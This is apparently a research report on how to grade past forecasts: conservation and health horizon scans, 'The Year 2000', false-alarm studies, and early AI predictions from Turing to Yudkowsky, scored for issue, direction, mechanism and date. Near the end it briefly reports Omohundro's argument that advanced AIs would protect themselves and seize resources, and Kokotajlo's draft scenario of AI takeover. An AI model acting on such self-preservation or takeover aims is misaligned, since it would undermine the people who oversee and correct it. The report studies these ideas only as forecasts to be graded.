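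The scan's precision is therefore 33% if only the widespread issues count and 73% if the moderate ones do too. Both are much higher than the health centre's 14%, but the two projects are hard to compare because the centre gave a verdict on every technology it assessed, while the conservation panel chose its top 15 issues from a much longer list. Sutherland and others who had worked on the scans also graded the issues, so hindsight bias could have affected the grades.

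People who cite the result have begun to describe it as stronger than it was. Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) write in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* that five of the issues "have become major global issues" and that another six grew in importance. In the original, five issues "appeared" to have had widespread effects, and the effects of six were moderate.

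Another difficulty is that papers, news stories and organisations' awareness all measure attention. An issue can attract attention without affecting wildlife much, and the scan may have drawn some of that attention. Fauna & Flora International, a conservation charity, developed its work on marine microplastics in response to the annual scans. This is a good result for the scan, but it also means the panel helped produce some of the evidence that its warning was right.

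Spain's programme for spotting new medical devices and tests has a similar problem. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from its main sources, 31% later had a full official assessment, in every case three years after the programme identified them. That is a useful lead time, but a full assessment shows only that officials thought a technology worth studying, and an alert from the programme could be one of their reasons.

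The attention a question gets can also understate its importance. In 2008, conservation scientists compiled a list of 100 research questions whose answers they thought would help most. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) used a questionnaire to rate each question's relevance, meaning how much difference an answer would make to conservation, and counted review articles to measure research effort. Some questions scored high on relevance but had few reviews, especially those about fresh water, the role of social structures, and whether conservation projects work.

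Jucker and colleagues present those questions as important gaps that researchers have neglected, whereas a grader who counted only publications would have marked them as failures. They did not test whether the 2008 group had picked the right hundred, since nobody rated questions from outside the list. Still, asking separately about importance and attention is a good practice that other reviews could copy.

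### Reviews that remember the successes

Most look-backs are much shorter than the 2019 review. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, by Kemp, Adam and colleagues, reviews its 2017 predecessor in one paragraph. It mentions four of the 2017 issues, all of which had developed. A Chinese researcher had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. In a field trial, crops engineered for better photosynthesis had grown about 20% more. Many of the Covid-19 vaccines then in development came from "platform" technologies first used against other diseases, which was an excellent hit. Military funding for bioengineering had "remained substantial", which was a weak hit because the forecast would have come true if nothing had changed.

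Kemp and colleagues don't say how many of the 2017 issues went nowhere, so readers can't calculate precision from their paragraph. Their new list differs substantially from the one published three years earlier, which is some evidence about reliability. The earlier panel had 27 people from Britain and the United States, and the new one had 38 from 13 countries. Kemp and colleagues attribute the change partly to the wider range of people, and also to better methods, a broader definition of bioengineering and developments in the field. If the choice of panel matters that much, one panel's hit rate is weak evidence about how well horizon scanning works in general.

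They also cite an earlier finding that the conservation scans named microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species an average of about six years before the public noticed them. A grader can measure lead time only for issues that arrived, so this average leaves out the ones that never did.

South Africa's scan is more instructive because its organisers describe what they got wrong. Their 2020 list included the spread of animal diseases to humans, just before Covid-19. They had focused on how the threat might encourage conservation by persuading people that human and animal health depend on each other. They did not foresee that lockdowns would keep tourists away from wildlife parks, and the country's tourism sector then lost more than 40% of its jobs. In the four-column record, the scan gets a yes for naming the issue, but it got the direction of the main early effect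 wrong and missed the mechanism, so the list would not have prepared a park manager for the loss of income.

Fracking in South Africa shows the danger of grading a scan too soon. About ten years ago, the government and energy companies became interested in fracking for shale gas in the dry Karoo region, but they gave up when the reserves proved smaller than expected and water too scarce. A grader at that point would have marked a warning about fracking as a false alarm. But Seymour and colleagues put fracking on their 2026 list, because new techniques use foam instead of water and can extract gas from small reserves. They propose reviewing each scan about every five years, which would let a grader correct such a verdict.

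### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

An older and much longer list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It named one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to grade them.

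*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a review in which eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale. "Bingo" and "Okay", the top two grades, were for things that had happened. "Not Yet" was for things that still might, "Oops" was for plain errors, and "What?" was short for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45% of them were. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to the home. Human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

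About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but none of the other eight fields did better than 50%. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, had already noticed the same contrast. He thought that anyone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have greatly overestimated the change in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Some forecasts failed for lack of demand. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores, for example, were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

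Kahn and Wiener did far worse on probabilities. They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. If that means they gave each item a chance of about 92%, which is roughly how Muehlhauser reads it, their Brier score was about 0.47, against 0.25 for answering 50% on every item. Yet a company that had used their computing forecasts to decide what to watch would have done well. The Brier score doesn't show this because it averages the computing forecasts with those on other subjects, such as hibernation.

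Neither result shows how much skill the list required. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were, so the computing forecasts may have been common opinion. Vague wording also made the forecasts hard to judge consistently. Judges differed greatly in how many they accepted, and they disagreed most over vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit" and least over items with a plain meaning, such as satellite broadcasts to the home.

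Forecasts from an earlier period had a similar success rate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions by Americans had come true or were coming true. Experts in a field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. This difference matches the South African scan and suggests that the mechanism column will usually be harder to get right than the first column.

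### Alarms that critics called false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tested a common claim among critics of regulation that governments overreact to imaginary dangers. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They then compared each case with reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, with reviews by national agencies and with the scientific literature.

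To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted to reduce the risk, and later evidence must have shown with high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four cases passed. Sorting their full list of cases by verdict gives these totals:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
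| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Nearly a third of the critics' examples were real risks, which shows that critics had used the label "false alarm" carelessly. But the 88 cases came from critics' writings, not from a sample of all warnings, so four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate for warnings in general.

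The definition of a false alarm also matters, and could change the result more than any difference between forecasters. Someone grading a list of issues would call the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism a false alarm, because large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. They also don't count any uncertain case as a false alarm. If all 32 of those turned out to be harmless, the false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total. Simpson and colleagues did nearly the opposite, counting a technology that the centre had flagged as a false alarm unless experts later saw a large impact.

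One of the four false alarms was partly right. American farm officials expected Southern corn leaf blight to return in 1971 after a destructive year, and encouraged farmers to plant extra corn. The blight returned but caused much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. If Kay is right, Kahn and Wiener made the opposite error about computing, naming the right field but underestimating how fast it would advance.

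### Warnings that people heeded

A warning that people act on can look mistaken afterwards, as happened with nitrites. Meat producers use nitrites to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines in the body, and American officials considered a ban. In 1978 they instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

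People who run horizon scans know about this problem. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, expect some of their issues to develop differently from the forecast because the scan is meant to let people act first. Simpson and colleagues make the same point about the health centre, which existed largely to help control how new technologies spread. Some of its 30 false alarms may have been technologies that officials contained because the centre had warned them.

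This could change the centre's score a great deal. Suppose ten of the 30 would have had a large impact without the warning. There would then be 15 hits, 20 false alarms and still two misses. Precision would rise from 14% to 43% and recall from 71% to 88%. Nobody knows the true number, but a grader can publish both versions to show how much the score depends on it.

Any forecaster who was wrong can also use the excuse that the warning worked, so the grader should ask for evidence that somebody acted on it early enough and on a large enough scale to have prevented the harm. In 1976, after a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and one of them died, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, and the virus did not reappear anywhere that winter,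 even in places with no such campaign. The vaccine can't have prevented an epidemic, so Hansen and Tickner were right to call this a false alarm.

They add that the decision was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time. The new strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and until then every new flu strain had led to a major epidemic. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have avoided most of the harm the campaign caused through a rare nerve disease. Grading a forecast that turned out to be a false alarm is different from grading the decision somebody based on it.

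When people have acted on a warning, the best comparison is with places that did nothing, if any exist. Otherwise the grader can check an earlier step in the chain of events. With nitrites, nobody could count the cancers that didn't happen, but inspectors could measure nitrosamines in bacon as the rules took effect. Forecasters can help by stating in advance what they expect if nobody acts, and which action would prevent it. The grader can then check one of these two claims even if people act and prevent the harm. Where the evidence is unclear, the grader should put the item in a separate category, as Hansen and Tickner did with their uncertain cases.

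### Counting the issues that nobody named

All of these reviews start from an existing list and trace what became of its items, so they can measure precision but not recall. Even the two misses in the reconstructed table for the health centre have limited value, because Simpson and colleagues graded predictions that the centre had made. Any technology the centre never examined would be missing from the table, so the true recall was probably below 71%.

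Conservation scientists do not seem to have published a count of misses for any of their annual scans. To make one, a separate group would list the developments that most affected wildlife between 2009 and 2019, remove those already well known in 2009, and count how many of the rest the panel had not named. The group could find candidates in new laws, changes in spending and revised lists of threats to species.

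For each miss, it would also help to know whether no participant submitted the issue or the panel voted it down. The first failure calls for a wider range of participants, and the second for a better way of choosing among submissions. To tell them apart, a grader needs the full list of submissions. Wintle and colleagues describe a scan that made this list available, in which Antarctic researchers reduced about 1,000 proposed questions to 80 and put all 1,000 in a public database.

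A long list also provides the baseline that Muehlhauser found missing for Kahn and Wiener. If the 15 issues that a panel selects turn out to matter no more often than the 80 or so that it rejects, its discussion and scoring added nothing. This test takes fairly little work, and it avoids arguments about what a panel could have known in advance, because both sets came from the same people at the same time.

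Some organisers might object that prediction was never the purpose of their scans. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the latest ten-year look-back argues that the value of horizon scanning lies less in prediction than elsewhere. This is reasonable, since a scan can start useful discussions about issues that never arrive. But anyone who takes this position should be as cautious about advertising a scan's correct predictions as about excusing its failed ones.

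### Applying this to AI

Important developments are rare in AI forecasting, as they were for the health centre, so a forecaster who flags most of them is likely to raise many false alarms too. A precision of 20% or 30% could still represent real skill, depending on how many of the plausible candidates mattered. The health centre had a definite set of candidates, whereas a grader of AI forecasts would have to assemble one from forecasters' long lists.

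The 80% score for computer predictions in *The Year 2000* is little reason for optimism about AI forecasts, because most of those predictions were that a technology would exist or come into wide use. A prediction that electricity will be the bottleneck for AI is a claim about causes, which is closer to the predictions about effects that Wise found less accurate.

Choosing when to grade a forecast is also harder in AI. Conservation scientists can wait ten years to see what happened to a pollutant, but a ten-year-old AI forecast may concern methods that nobody uses any more. Grading after one year would produce too many verdicts of "not yet". A first review after two or three years and another later seems a reasonable compromise, if the grader publishes any changed verdicts alongside the original ones.

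Warnings that people acted on will probably be harder to identify too. American inspectors published rules on nitrites and tested the bacon, whereas an AI company can fix a dangerous fault before releasing a model and tell nobody. Unless the company keeps a record of what it changed and why, a grader who sees only that the harm never occurred will mark a good warning as a false alarm.

Conservationists' 2016 horizon scan included the rise of artificial superintelligence, and the 2026 edition highlights it as an issue that has developed rapidly. The 2016 scan deserves credit in the first column for naming it so early. But the scan was about threats and opportunities for wildlife, and rapid progress in AI does not by itself show that it has affected wildlife.

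## AI forecasts from 1950 to 2014

Most of the famous early predictions about AI are remembered for their dates, which were usually wrong. In the same texts, the forecasters also explained what they thought progress depended on, and several of them were much more accurate about that.

To score these forecasts, a grader needs a list of the variables that mattered. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems are neural networks. These programs are loosely modelled on brain cells and learn from examples by adjusting billions of internal numbers. Companies train them on trillions of words, using enormous amounts of computing power, and a few general designs handle translation, programming and mathematics. This report therefore uses three variables, though another grader might add more: learning from examples, computing power, and designs general enough to benefit from more of both.

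### Turing and the machine that learns

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

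Turing thought the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. An ordinary home computer had that much memory by 2000. He thought more speed was "probably not necessary" and that the main problem would be programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program that could learn as a child does, and then educating it.

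Turing gets a clear yes for naming learning. He also foresaw that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", a problem that researchers now work on full-time.

Turing's mechanism was only partly right, because he dismissed speed as an obstacle. A small modern language model with seven billion adjustable numbers performs about 14 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A computer of 1950, running roughly a thousand operations a second, would have needed more than five months to produce each word or piece. Turing judged the machine a thousand times faster than the brain by comparing a single electronic part with a single nerve cell, but this ignores the billions of nerve cells that work at once. He also guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, whereas language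 models are trained on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

Turing's date was about 25 years early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The interrogators judged the model to be the human 73% of the time. A lenient grader could date the first pass to 2014, when a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. That chatbot met Turing's threshold with hardly any of the learning he thought necessary.

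### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech he had prepared with Allen Newell, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The speech predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

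In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell considered heuristics the decisive factor. These are rules of thumb that let a program look at promising options without trying every one. Simon and Newell expected heuristics to extend computers from well-structured problems, which have numbers and a known method, to ill-structured ones. Their example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, a task that relies more on words than numbers. The forecast deserves credit because people now routinely use AI to draft policies.

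The theorem prediction best illustrates the four columns. Simon and Newell named the capability and got the direction right. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The deadline was November 1967, so the result came more than 58 years late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra. If a grader counts that result as important, the error falls to 29 years.

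Enthusiasts would have awarded the prize much sooner. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quotes a leading researcher who praised a program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had published it around the year 300.

The mechanism is rated "mostly wrong". In 1958 Simon, Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw thought that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they needed. Evidence against heuristics was already emerging. Their own program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard logic text, and, as Dreyfus points out, a program by Hao Wang soon proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. A trained network's estimate of which step looks promising is arguably a heuristic too,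 but the network learned it from examples, whereas Simon and Newell's programs used rules that people had written.

The chess forecast scores better, although IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, about 30 years after the deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) attributes part of the delay to the many doublings of computing power that the win required. Heuristics are scored "partly right" because Deep Blue used chess knowledge supplied by people but also examined some 200 million positions a second.

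The music prediction was too vague to grade well. Simon told his audience that a computer in Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting, so the forecast had partly come true before he made it. The psychology prediction failed, since most psychologists still state their theories in ordinary words and statistics. Conversable Economist omits the prediction's last few words, so in its version theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Most psychological theories already were qualitative statements, so a grader using that version would have to mark the failed prediction as correct.

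### Dreyfus on what the programs lacked

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation before Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast period ended. He found a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little success. Simon and Newell's own chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

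Dreyfus argued that these failures all arose because programs of the time used guided search, trial and error, and exhaustive lists in place of human abilities. People notice what is relevant without checking everything, an ability he called fringe consciousness. They also distinguish the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and cope with ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning.

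That diagnosis was excellent, so he gets a yes for the issue. His other marks are mixed. He was right that the existing approach would stall, but he concluded that two of his four kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only prototype. Neural networks now handle context and ambiguity well, and they run on digital computers. A generous grader could call him half right about the brain, since it inspired the networks, but his claim was about the machine itself. He gave no date.

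A reader in 1965 who trusted Hubert Dreyfus would rightly have stopped funding hand-written rules, but might also have stopped funding all AI on digital computers. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he advised researchers to aim for a partnership in which computers did the formal symbol processing that suited them. Few AI researchers were willing to listen. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties.

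### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, whether AI deserved its funding. He spent two months on the question. His survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), gives one general cause for the field's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the items in a program's knowledge grows far faster than the number of items.

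If each chess position has 30 possible moves, looking two moves ahead means checking 900 lines of play, and looking ten ahead means checking about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, this combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the advantages of more computing power.

In his 1973 report on AI, James Lighthill identified a real obstacle, the combinatorial explosion, and got his main date right. Some scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported the general conclusion that it was unrealistic to expect a general system that learns from a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and none appeared by then.

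Lighthill was wrong about what would follow from the obstacle. Extra computing power did help in chess, 25 years after he wrote, and it helped much more once networks could learn which few possibilities were worth examining. He considered reading handwriting "completely out of reach", yet American banks were using neural networks to read cheques by the late 1990s. He mentioned neural networks with mild approval, but as models for people who study the brain rather than as a way to build useful machines.

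He also forecast that AI would split into practical automation and brain science, and that the general research between them would wither. This held fairly well for the 25 years his forecast covered. The trend then reversed, as one family of methods took over speech, translation, handwriting and theorem proving, which he had listed as separate practical aims. Over fifty years, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland turned out to be right in his objection, published in the same volume, that the general research had a clear purpose of its own, which was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour.

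Lighthill's forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after his report. But no country produced a general learning system by 2000, including those that ignored the report, so he deserves the mark for the date.

### A survey of imaginary products

Also in 1973, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues tried a more systematic method in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each area might yield. They then asked AI experts, in a Delphi survey, when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also asked whether its applications and social effects were possible, and whether they were desirable.

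This survey needs one row in the record for each product. The organisers chose the products, so they are responsible for that choice, while the experts are responsible for the dates. No question covers what would hold a product back, so the mechanism column is empty. Asking for two dates was a good idea that later surveys could copy, because it prevents arguments like the one over whether handwriting recognition arrived when a laboratory first demonstrated it or when a bank first used it.

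### Computing power, emulated brains and architecture

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for decades that AI mainly lacked computing power. In his 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he estimated that a program could do the retina's work with a billion instructions a second. Because the brain is up to 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and a graphics card that cost $1,600 in 2022 comes close.

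Moravec gets a yes for the issue, a "right" for direction and an "about right" for the date of the hardware. His mechanism was only partly right. A fast chip does not think, and most of the benefit came from training networks on tens of thousands of such chips for months at a time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, criticise a whole family of forecasts that they call "Moore's law hence AI", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Such forecasts assume that AI needs only "grind", meaning money and hard work, and usually give no argument that it needs no new insight. The objection was fair, since AI did need new ideas. But the forecasts they criticised had picked one of the factors that mattered most. (Later forecasts built on biological anchors also start from the brain's computing power.)

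In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson thought the most likely route was brain emulation, scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer. If people built AI another way, he expected the hard part to be content, the vast store of knowledge a mind needs. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. He expected many firms to share in the progress. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, the basic design of the mind. He thought a few deep insights might let one small project build an AI that improved itself and quickly surpassed all competitors.

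Nobody has emulated a human brain, so emulation counts as a false alarm so far. Hanson's emphasis on content was broadly right, because today's models owe much of their ability to human writing, though they learned from it in training rather than having it entered by hand as rules. Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture was also right. The transformer, a design published in 2017, underlies most leading systems, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. However, very large companies built these systems, several of them are close in capability, and much of the improvement came from more data and computing power, which neither man made central to his argument. Neither gave a date precise enough to score.

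### Ranking the forecasters in two ways

| Forecast | Issue named | Direction | Mechanism | Number or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a machine that learns | Yes | Right | Partly right; dismissed speed | About 25 years early |
| Simon and Newell: theorem | Yes | Right | Mostly wrong | About 58 years early |
| Simon and Newell: chess | Yes | Right | Partly right | About 30 years early |
| Dreyfus: relevance and ambiguity | Yes | Right about the stall, wrong about the limit | Partly right; blamed digital computers | Not stated |
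| Lighthill: combinatorial explosion | Yes | Right until 2000, then wrong | Partly right | Right |
| Firschein and colleagues: products | Product by product | Product by product | Not asked | Product by product |
| Moravec: computing power | Yes | Right | Partly right | About right |
| Hanson: brain emulation | False alarm so far | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Not stated |
| Hanson: content | Yes | Right | Partly right | Not stated |
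| Yudkowsky: architecture | Yes | Partly right | Partly right | Not stated |

Lighthill and Moravec do best on date error, followed by Turing and then Simon and Newell. Dreyfus, Hanson and Yudkowsky can't be ranked on this measure. Turing and Moravec do best when forecasters are ranked by the issue they named, since each named an issue on the reference list. Lighthill falls well behind them in this ranking because he named a reason for failure but overlooked the way around it.

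Turing's and Lighthill's forecasts would have led a research council to different decisions. A council that followed Lighthill in 1973 would have had accurate expectations for the rest of the century and would have withdrawn from general AI. One that followed Turing would have expected success too early but would have funded work on machine learning. Lighthill was the better guide for a council that wanted results within ten years, and Turing was the better guide for one that wanted to be good at AI eventually.

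Simon and Newell's errors look worse as a proportion of the time they allowed. Turing's fifty-year forecast took about 75 years, or 50% longer than he predicted, while the theorem Simon and Newell expected within ten years took nearly seven times that long. A company that hired mathematicians in 1958 to work with the new machines would have gone bankrupt long before 2026, so a forecast that named the right capability would have been of little use to it.

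### How Armstrong and colleagues graded famous predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) was the most careful attempt of the period to grade forecasts like these. It sorts predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if X happens, Y will follow"), plans, and "issues and metastatements". The last type covers claims about obstacles to AI or about how AIs in general will behave, so it comes close to issue identification. The paper also lists six prediction methods, from causal models to non-expert judgement.

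They extract a claim that events could prove false, identify its hidden assumptions, and test it against any available evidence. For models that extend a historical trend, they ask whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test. In Hanson's model, humanity is due for another leap in growth, judging by the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry. The model does badly because a different climate or a Europe without much coal could easily have changed those dates.

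Armstrong and colleagues then applied the method to five cases. One was the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They judge that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time because it had distinguished organisers and a detailed plan, but that it turned out very wrong. They call Dreyfus, an outsider with a combative style, astoundingly prescient, though they fault him for pushing his claims too far.

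Their verdict on the Dartmouth proposal is mostly about its timescale. The proposal names language, abstract concepts and machines that improve themselves, which all became central to AI, so it would get a yes for each. It also promised less than people remember, only that ten people could make a "significant advance" on one or more of these problems in two months. But it got the mechanism wrong. The organisers assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, whereas neural networks succeed at many things that nobody can describe precisely.

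John Searle's "Chinese room" argument imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Searle put no limit on what such a system could do, so the graders had to extract predictions from the intuitions around the argument. They found three and marked two as correct. One of those two was that AI based on hand-written symbols would fail, which the graders could extract only because they knew what to look for. They thought it was too early to judge the third prediction, that projects using brain-like components would do better. That prediction now looks wrong if it refers to hardware.

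Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and gain resources. The graders accepted that AIs could behave this way, but found too little evidence that they very probably would. Separating the weak and strong versions of a warning is useful because otherwise a forecaster can make the strong claim and later take credit for the weak one.

Only the remaining case, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, has enough items to count. He published them in a 1999 book, and the graders split them into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, working through the statements in random order and allowing the predictions until 2011 to come true. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. A separate group of volunteers, who worked without the random order, rated 57% false or weakly false. Investigations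 that Kurzweil commissioned had given him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his judgement. Like the reviews of horizon scans, these scores measure precision but not recall.

They concluded that expert judgement about AI is generally poor, especially about dates. They argued partly from psychology, which finds that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, whereas someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. They also used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Those dates were widely scattered, over a third of them fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions appeared no different from those of non-experts.

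That last finding was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public data had no column for who was an expert. The analysis had instead used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so some people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong's later breakdown, based on very sparse data, shows large differences between groups. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

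After this correction, the psychological argument, the wide scatter of dates, and the contrast between Dartmouth and Dreyfus still hold, but the claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds.

### Why somebody always turns out to have been right

The forecasts in this history are not a random sample. People remember Dreyfus because events bore out much of what he wrote, and Simon and Newell because they were so badly wrong. Forecasters who were moderately wrong about less interesting questions have been forgotten, so the row of yeses in the table doesn't show how often people in the field named the right issue.

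These forecasters also named so many factors that it would be surprising if the decisive ones were missing. The ten were storage, programming, learning, heuristics, relevance, the combinatorial explosion, computing power, emulation, content and architecture. If twenty forecasters each picked one of ten factors at random, and only one factor turned out to matter, the chance that at least one forecaster picked it would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Historians would then credit that forecaster with foresight that none of the twenty had, and hindsight bias would add to the forecaster's reputation.

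Even a thorough search of published predictions gives a skewed sample, because most experts never publish one. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, whereas several well-known public predictions from before 1980 named dates that passed without it. The 2012 database treated each survey as one prediction by its median respondent. A reader of Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* objected that this threw away useful data, and the database did lack ordinary researchers' forecasts of distant dates.

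A fairer test would use a complete set of documents, regardless of how famous their authors were. A grader could take every paper from the 1973 conference where Firschein and colleagues presented their survey, record which factor each author thought was holding the field back, and count how many named learning or computing power. The grader could then follow those authors to later conferences. Picking the right one of ten factors once is weak evidence of skill, but a forecaster guessing at random would have a one in a thousand chance of doing it three times in a row.

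## Scenario forecasts since 2021 and the people who graded them

A scenario forecast describes the future as a story. Its author names dozens of issues in a few pages and has to explain how one leads to another, so a grader can usually fill in all four columns of the record. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, the best-known AI scenario from before the chatbot boom, appeared in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote it for a workshop on such scenarios. He drafted a history of 2022, then drafted each later year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened. He expected events to depart from the story quickly, and wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021.

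In the story, companies train ever larger models, and people talk to chatbots for fun. Around 2024 the models stop growing and the excitement fades, while propagandists use the technology. Engineers then learn to combine many calls to a model into larger systems, and by 2026 AI assistants do useful work.

Kokotajlo's published story ends just before his most extreme prediction. In a later comment, he wrote that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that the trends behind the earlier chapters had led him to that outcome. Graders have therefore marked only the less extreme part of his forecast.

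### A rubric from a study of science fiction writers

Jonny Spicer graded 35 predictions from the chapters on 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Each prediction got a mark for correctness, from 0 (plainly wrong) to 2 (plainly right), and a mark for difficulty, from 1 to 5. A difficulty of 1 meant the point was already common knowledge, 2 that experts agreed on it, and 3 that it was speculative but followed existing trends. Predictions that were above the trend or oddly detailed got a 4, and those with no trend behind them got a 5. Multiplying the two marks gives a "smartness" score of up to 10.

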